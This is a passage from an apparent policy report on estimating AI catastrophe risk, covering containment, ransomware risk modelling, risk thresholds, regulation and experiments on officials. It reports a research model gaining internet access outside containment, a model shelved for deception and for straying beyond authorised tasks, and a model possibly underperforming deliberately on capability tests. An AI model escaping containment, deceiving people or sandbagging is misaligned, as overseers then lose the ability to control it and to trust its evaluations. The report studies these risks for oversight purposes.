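In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

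OpenAI's published explanation links the pause to this event, and the accounts of it give no probability of harm. A tenfold change in the estimated chance of serious harm, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, would probably have made no difference, because the company had found a hole in its containment and had good reason to stop until it understood the problem.

Estimates could have been more useful in deciding when to restart. Someone had to judge whether the new controls were good enough, which depended on what a model could do before they took effect. A delay of thirty-five seconds may be short enough to interrupt a long attack on another company's network but too long to prevent a model from copying a password. An analyst would have to work through such scenarios to estimate how much risk the controls remove.

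On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

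Test results therefore appear to have been the basis for the decision. These results can be numerical, such as the share of trials in which a model deceives its user, but they measure behaviour in tests rather than the probability of harm after release. The summer's break-ins had also made another failure more damaging for OpenAI, so the test scores may not fully explain the decision.

OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case need not estimate the likelihood or severity of harm. Some researchers want to add probabilities to these arguments. This is demanding, because an argument that depends on ten independent claims, each 99 per cent certain, is only about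 90 per cent certain.

### A ransomware attack in six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed public attempt to calculate harm from a model's test scores. Its researchers and their co-authors divide the work into six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

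The researchers first combined types of attacker, target and method into hundreds of possible scenarios and selected nine. In the one they worked through in most detail, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software exposed to the internet, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

In the second step, analysts break the scenario into four factors: the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

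The third step is to estimate a baseline, the damage that would occur without help from AI. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates who use ransomware supplied by larger groups. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person gangs, that 40 per cent of the gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of the remainder got in through unpatched software. This left about ten gangs.

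They had three estimates of the number of attempts. A gang's working time allowed about 150 a year, records of past attacks suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. They chose 200. They calculated the chance of success from nine tactics that can fail, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have worked.

| What the gang must do | Chance | Running product |
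|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run its own code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 21% |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 12% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000, and the other $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims if 30 per cent of them pay a mean of $550,000. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, they complete 128 attacks and cause about $102 million of damage.

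Murray and colleagues checked this against what was known about the ransomware business. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One firm estimated the 2024 total at $813 million. The comparison supports the ransom part of the estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage.

### Adding AI to the estimate

In the fourth step, analysts choose evidence of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model must find, exploit or repair. Murray and colleagues matched each factor to one benchmark, often loosely. For example, they matched the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang can encrypt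 files.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, in which experts estimate what each factor would be if the gangs had an imaginary AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. For each factor, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers with one another and revise them.

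Getting answers from experts is slow. The ransomware scenario needs 50 answers from each expert per round, and nine of the 43 specialists Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they replaced the specialists with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst.

In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a range of possible annual damage. The simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario show how AI changes each factor:

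| | No AI | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Damage per year | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

The last three rows of the AI columns multiply the most likely values, which is how Murray and colleagues calculated the $102 million. With the AI of autumn 2025, no single factor doubles, but the combined increases multiply the damage by about two and a half. With the stronger system, the chance of success more than doubles and the damage rises nearly sixfold. AI models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so the last column may better describe current systems.

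The most likely total in the full simulation is lower, at $103 million a year for the AI of autumn 2025, with a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. That range is about 200-fold, even though the crime is familiar and has many past cases. The range for nuclear war caused by a false alarm, which has never happened, was 350-fold.

### What the ransomware estimate leaves out

The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. Neither group has a track record on this question, so a company could not settle the disagreement by choosing the more accurate group.

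Some answers were odd. One human expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower harm estimates for an AI system that could solve harder tasks. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, they predicted that the AI of autumn 2025 would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly to their ranges being narrower than the baseline's.

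In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a more encouraging test of a human reviewer. They altered 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that a careful specialist can catch a bad input, though the test covered only one specialist and three altered inputs.

The method also treats some factors as unrelated when they are probably linked. If attacks succeed more often, for example, more gangs will want to try. Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 22 experts, write that analysts can rarely justify assuming independence, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link would take a lot of work. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and analysts would have to estimate the strength of each link with little data.

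The most serious shared weakness may be in the tests. If a company's testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, every factor that depends on the score will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues did not include this possibility, but they expect it would outweigh every other uncertainty if they did.

Two of the simplifications matter particularly to a company deciding on a release. Murray and colleagues assume that every gang has unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve. The first assumption is easy to change in principle. Under the simple multiplication, the AI of autumn 2025 adds about $160 million a year to the damage, which would fall to about $16 million if safeguards kept nine gangs in ten from using it. A capability threshold cannot provide this kind of information, but the estimate would depend on the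 company's figure for how well its own safeguards work.

The nine scenarios also don't add up to an AI model's total risk, because they are narrow examples and the risk includes attacks that nobody has modelled. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound is acceptable for comparing two defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. The experts also estimated averages and may not have allowed enough for rare, enormous losses, which would make the estimates too low as well.

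No one can yet check the results against events. Murray and colleagues hope to predict the outcomes of controlled studies in which some participants have AI help and others do not. They also think some of the increases they predict would be large enough for security companies to notice. But criminals' and defenders' tools are both changing, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to one AI system. Even so, these estimates are easier to test than the takeover estimates, which forecasters cannot score until it is too late to act on them.

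Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They think the comparisons may already help defenders decide where to concentrate, and that publishing the numbers lets critics identify the ones they dispute. In the ransomware scenario, for example, someone who thinks 200 attempts a year is too high can change that figure and see the effect.

### Scenarios priced by insurers

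The ransomware method works best for crimes that already happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with disasters nobody has thought of yet. They argue that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones, and that a probability has little meaning while the list of possible events is so incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick had the same worry about nuclear reactors and responded by adding a category called "other".

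Carpenter and colleagues propose a process for gradually identifying catastrophes that no one has yet imagined. One team would write detailed accounts of catastrophes caused by AI. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise.

The precedent comes from US terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium, the weight of the explosive, and the wind speed and direction. With these details, each insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the area, without having to believe that the attack would occur.

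Separating the writers from the underwriters matters because someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may come to think it likely. Carpenter and colleagues think the method could also reduce excessive fear, because a vivid story with implausible steps would receive a low probability.

Underwriters are good at pricing buildings and lost business, which helps in estimating the size of a loss. But they have no claims history for AI catastrophes, so their probabilities would still be judgements. The World Bank's pandemic insurance also showed that once money depends on a scenario, the parties have an interest in defining it narrowly. Carpenter and colleagues avoid some of this by using underwriting to inform decisions without requiring anyone to sell a policy.

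### Choosing a capability threshold with a risk threshold

Companies can use both capability thresholds and estimates of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which limit the risk of harm directly. A company might decide, for instance, that its model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but it is harder to evaluate reliably.

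"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. The uncertain risk estimates still inform the capability thresholds, but staff do not have to argue about them every time they finish a model.

A company might decide, for example, that its model may add no more than $300 million a year to the damage in the ransomware scenario. On the simple multiplication, the AI of autumn 2025 adds about $160 million and the stronger system about $490 million. The company would set its capability threshold between the two systems' test scores and require stronger safeguards for any model that reached it.

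If the estimates were ten times too low, the AI of autumn 2025 would already be adding $1.6 billion, and the company should have set a much stricter threshold. The human and simulated experts disagreed by about a factor of ten in places. The method does not remove this uncertainty, but it lets a company examine it before a release is at stake, when there is less pressure to reach a convenient answer.

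After 1968, American weapon designers turned a 1 in a million limit on accidental detonation into requirements for switches that they could test. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Both industries can test the parts and know how they fit together. Nobody has that knowledge of a large AI model, whose developers train it on data instead of designing its internal workings.

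The risk of losing control of AI would be harder still to estimate, because analysts have no baseline of past takeovers to start from. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate their own equivalent of Compton's limit before building a superintelligent system.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with absolute requirements for the worst outcomes. They argue that AI will need both. Until researchers can prove more about how models behave, a company can adopt simple prohibitions that require no probability estimate, such as OpenAI's rule against live internet access during frontier training.

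Someone must also decide how much harm is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately make that decision. A company that sets its own limit, estimates its own risk and profits from the release has a stronger conflict of interest than the Department of Homeland Security had in Kansas.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring estimates. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models, must model those risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

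A company can meet this obligation without a numerical estimate, because the code accepts semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates too, such as a position on a risk matrix or a description in words. The code also requires companies to define in advance the levels of risk they will accept. They must describe these levels in terms of a model's capabilities and may add estimates of harm. Each company chooses its own levels, so the code sets no common maximum probability.

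Signatories to the code have to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define the term and that experts do not agree on what it means. Two companies could give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100 for similar models, and each could argue that its method was the best available.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could more easily punish a company for having no risk assessment than for having a poor one, at least until experts agree on a standard.

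The White House accord is at an earlier stage. According to Reuters, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring outside auditors. The commitments reported by early December 2026 do not include a probability or an expected loss, though the standards could still add one. Auditors can do useful work without such an estimate, for example by checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

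Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. Congress set no such limit for the Kansas laboratory, which went ahead despite a critical review.

Anthropic based its decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on a capability threshold, not an estimate of harm. No probability of harm visibly guided OpenAI's decisions to pause training and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The ransomware estimates have not visibly guided any company's decision either, and the people who made them advise against using them that way for now. The estimates have, however, informed researchers' thinking about how to assess AI risk. The EU code requires companies to produce estimates but does not require them to stop at any particular number.

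## Experiments on how officials respond to numerical probabilities

Case histories don't show what NASA or the British government would have done without an estimate. An experimenter can give a number to randomly chosen officials and different information to others, so any consistent difference between the groups comes from the number. But most of these experiments involve hypothetical choices, and few use probabilities as small as those in catastrophe models.

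### Words or percentages

Intelligence agencies often describe uncertainty in words such as "likely", partly for fear that a percentage would make a guess look scientific and so encourage leaders to take risks. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether this happens, using 407 students at two US military colleges. Most were senior officers, and the rest came from the State Department, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

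At the National War College, 208 officials judged three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some read the probabilities in words and others read matching percentages. At Air University, 199 officials judged only the hostage rescue, in the version that was neither the most nor the least promising. Another 1,458 members of the public took the longer survey online.

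In the middle version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely", or 65 per cent likely, that the hostages were at a certain compound. If they were, special forces were "very likely", or 80 per cent likely, to bring them out alive. There was an even chance of American casualties. Participants rated their support for the raid on a seven-point scale.

| Who | Proposals | Change in support when percentages replaced words |
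|---|---|---|
| National War College | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| National War College | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 (significant) |
| Air University | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 (significant) |
| Public | All three | −0.45 (significant) |

Percentages did not consistently encourage risk-taking in any group. The evidence that they discourage it is strong for the public and mixed for officials. At the National War College, the drop in risk-taking was significant in only one of nine versions, which could be chance, but officials at the Air University reacted in much the same way to the same version. The Air University officials who saw percentages were also more willing to wait for more information, scoring 4.11 compared with 3.14 for those who did not see them.

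Anyone who reads the percentages can multiply them and see that the raid has only a 52 per cent chance of success, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". But Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the percentages made people weigh the risk more carefully or simply put them off.

The probabilities in this scenario are closer to the 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use in the 2022 intelligence estimate than to a yearly risk of 1 per cent or less. The risky option in the scenario was to act, whereas with a catastrophe it is often to do nothing. A number that makes officials want more information could therefore delay a vaccine order or a lockdown.

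### Officials as forecasters

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 National War College officials to estimate probabilities themselves. The 35 questions were mostly factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some officials answered in percentages and others chose among seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

The experimenters used the Brier score, which squares the difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false) and averages the results. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. To compare the two groups fairly, the experimenters converted all answers, both percentages and phrases, to the same seven values. Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of converting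 the phrases shrank the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent, but it remained significant. Among officials who scored better than the median, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports probability estimates from 1,894 officials of more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

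In this larger study, answering in words rather than percentages made no meaningful difference. This weakens the earlier case against percentages, though the study confirms that officials are overconfident either way. Reading for two minutes about past participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a good improvement for so little time, but the average was still worse than the score from answering 50 per cent to every question.

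The surveys measure quick intuitions. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Professionals who have time and expect someone to check their work may therefore do better than the surveys suggest.

These experiments don't show how well officials judge a risk of 1 in 1,000, because none of them tested such risks. The phrases in the 2017 experiment would not help, because "remote" covered everything from 0 to 14 per cent. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe and the 1 in a million limit for accidental nuclear detonation would have received the same label. Percentages may make people too certain, but replacing them with these phrases removes most of the information about rare catastrophes.

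### Showing negotiators a model's forecast

The experiment closest to showing officials a catastrophe model took place at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, questioned 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators. Each estimated the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2 degrees Celsius, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, or more than 4. Only 18 per cent gave probabilities that added up to 100 per cent.

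The policymakers then saw the range of forecasts that major climate models gave for one path of future emissions, and estimated the four probabilities again for that path. About 19 per cent adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards them. But on average, their answers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar beliefs and moved further towards the forecasts.

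Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators revised their answers less than other policymakers did, perhaps because they hesitated to depart from their country's position. Some may also have answered an easier question, how much warming they expected overall, instead of how much they expected on the given path.

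The format of the forecasts made some difference to policymakers. Those who saw a dot for each model's forecast, as well as the average and range, gave estimates closer to the models' forecasts than did those who saw only the average and range. The students responded much the same to every format, so tests on students alone would not have revealed this effect.

The experiment suggests that officials would resist Hellman's range for nuclear war or a survey's figure for AI, much as the AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament held on to their own estimates after months of discussion. It cannot show that they would be wrong to resist, because most catastrophe estimates have much weaker support than climate forecasts, which come from many research groups whose models a reader can compare. An official who gives such estimates little weight may be right to do so.

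### How much the size of an effect counts

A tenfold change in an estimate made no visible difference to many of the decisions in the case histories. Toma and Bell (2022) measured a similar insensitivity directly in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. Their participants in 2021 were 192 federal employees from 22 US agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

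The employees put values on programmes whose impact varied. A programme that did 1 per cent more good was worth only about 0.33 per cent more to them, though it would have been worth 1 per cent more if they had cared only about impact. If the same pattern holds for larger differences, they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much.

Toma and Bell tried two remedies, showing programmes side by side and combining several features of impact into one measure. These raised the response from 0.33 to about 0.53. At 0.53, a tenfold difference in impact would slightly more than triple the value. Members of the public started lower, at 0.21, and improved by a similar amount. Experience with evaluating programmes did not make the employees more sensitive to impact, according to the World Bank's blog post on the study, *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* Toma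 and Bell attribute part of the problem to the difficulty of the task, so officials may need help with the arithmetic more than persuasion that the size of the impact matters.

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) found that the size of a programme's effect influenced officials' recommendations more than any other feature. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice and staff wellbeing. Each programme had up to 15 randomly varied features, and the officials chose which, if any, to recommend.

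| Difference between programmes | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised trial instead of focus groups | +2.2 points (not significant) |

These results are compatible with Toma and Bell's, because an official can strongly prefer a large effect to none and still hardly distinguish a large effect from one ten times larger. More worryingly, the quality of the evidence had little influence on officials. They even rated a study as more rigorous when it reported a large effect. If they treat catastrophe estimates the same way, a bold claim about how much a policy would reduce the risk will persuade them more than a careful one. The estimated risk reduction is often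 the weakest number in the calculation, as it was in Shulman and Thornley's case for spending $400 billion.

Officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. This choice is especially important for rare disasters. A policy that lowers a yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 cuts it by 50 per cent, or by 0.005 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the effect sound much larger.

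Only 0.7 per cent of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and just 2.5 per cent of participants held elected office. Participants may have been unusually interested in research. If so, the officials who ignored the email are probably at least as indifferent to method as those who took part.

### Research that changed a policy

Few experiments follow officials long enough to see what they do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) did so with mayors in Brazil, who have considerable power over local policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained the letters and reported trials in which they had increased payment.

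About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of towns in the comparison group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points, which implies an average gain of about 4 points across all the invited towns.

The session gave mayors more than numbers, so the numbers may not explain all of its effect. Some mayors may never have heard of reminder letters, and a recommendation without numbers might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues found that attending had no effect on mayors' use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which partly rules out the possibility that the session worked simply by making mayors think about tax.

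In a separate experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn the result of a real trial by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the trial was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

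Sample size mattered more to these mayors than to the US local officials, perhaps because the mayors saw only two facts about each study, while the US officials saw as many as 15. Officials may consider how analysts made an estimate when they receive only one, but just look for the biggest number when they are comparing many proposals.

The letters were an easy test because they cost little, a mayor can order them without asking anyone, and the town can see the extra revenue within a year or so. A programme against pandemics or asteroids costs far more, needs the consent of a legislature, and may never produce a visible result. The experiment shows that research can have instrumental use under favourable conditions, but Hjort and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for expensive policies.

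### Experiments on nuclear war and AI

Most experiments on catastrophes have tested members of the public and varied the consequences. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports surveys of 2,957 American adults, who read about an invented war with Iran. They chose between continuing a ground war that would cost a stated number of American lives, from 100 to 40,000, and ending it with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Support for a strike rose with the number of troops it would save.

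Support also depended on how the same number of lives saved was presented. A strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 lives. When participants saw both strikes together, some who had rejected the smaller one came to accept it as the lesser evil. Comparing programmes side by side made people more sensitive to impact in Toma and Bell's study, but here a comparison made 100,000 deaths seem tolerable, so the effect of a comparison depends heavily on who chooses the alternatives.

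Information about consequences can also reduce support for a strike. *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports a poll in the United States and Britain that described a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Among supporters of the governing parties, those who had read about the likely climate effects of nuclear war were a third less likely to back nuclear retaliation. Like the original nuclear winter research, the poll described a consequence without giving its probability.

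*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports the largest field experiment on legislators about AI, which measured their attention, not their policy decisions. A think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Compared with a message about the think tank itself, expert information raised clicks and webinar sign-ups by 28 per cent and a story raised them by 34 per cent, which the researchers treat as equally effective. Stories did at least as well as expertise on a highly technical subject, which is consistent with Senator Sanders's office citing actual break-ins instead of a probability to justify a ban on superintelligence.

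Other studies are related to the question but do not answer it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a risk, then had them compare regulations with different aims and forms, but it did not vary the stated size of the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among a Harvard audience rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk may be easy to persuade.

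No randomised study appears to have given officials a probability of AI catastrophe and measured what they then decided. Such a study would not be hard to design. Officials could read about the same remedy at the same price, with the yearly risk randomly set at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and say whether they would pay for it. Another group could read the same figures with a description of how uncertain they are.

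### Comparing the experiments with the cases

The experiments support several patterns in the case histories. They found that officials respond weakly to size, which fits the small budget request for influenza vaccines that followed the White House study. They also found that cost and politics matter, which fits the contrast between the cheap asteroid alert and the expensive asteroid search. Their finding that side-by-side comparison helps fits the British decision to impose restrictions in March 2020.

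These experiments cannot reproduce the pressure on an analyst whose client wants a building, as in Kansas, or the spread of an idea through an agency over 20 years. They also mostly test individuals, while committees and legislatures make the large decisions. Friedman cites research showing that individual biases persist in groups, but groups also have to deal with budgets, rivals and lawyers.

The most important gap in these experiments is that none asked officials to commit to a threshold for responding before they saw the estimate, as the asteroid warning network and the World Bank had done. Researchers could have half of the participants choose a threshold first and the other half decide after seeing the estimate, then check whether the first group followed its own rule when the estimate was inconvenient.
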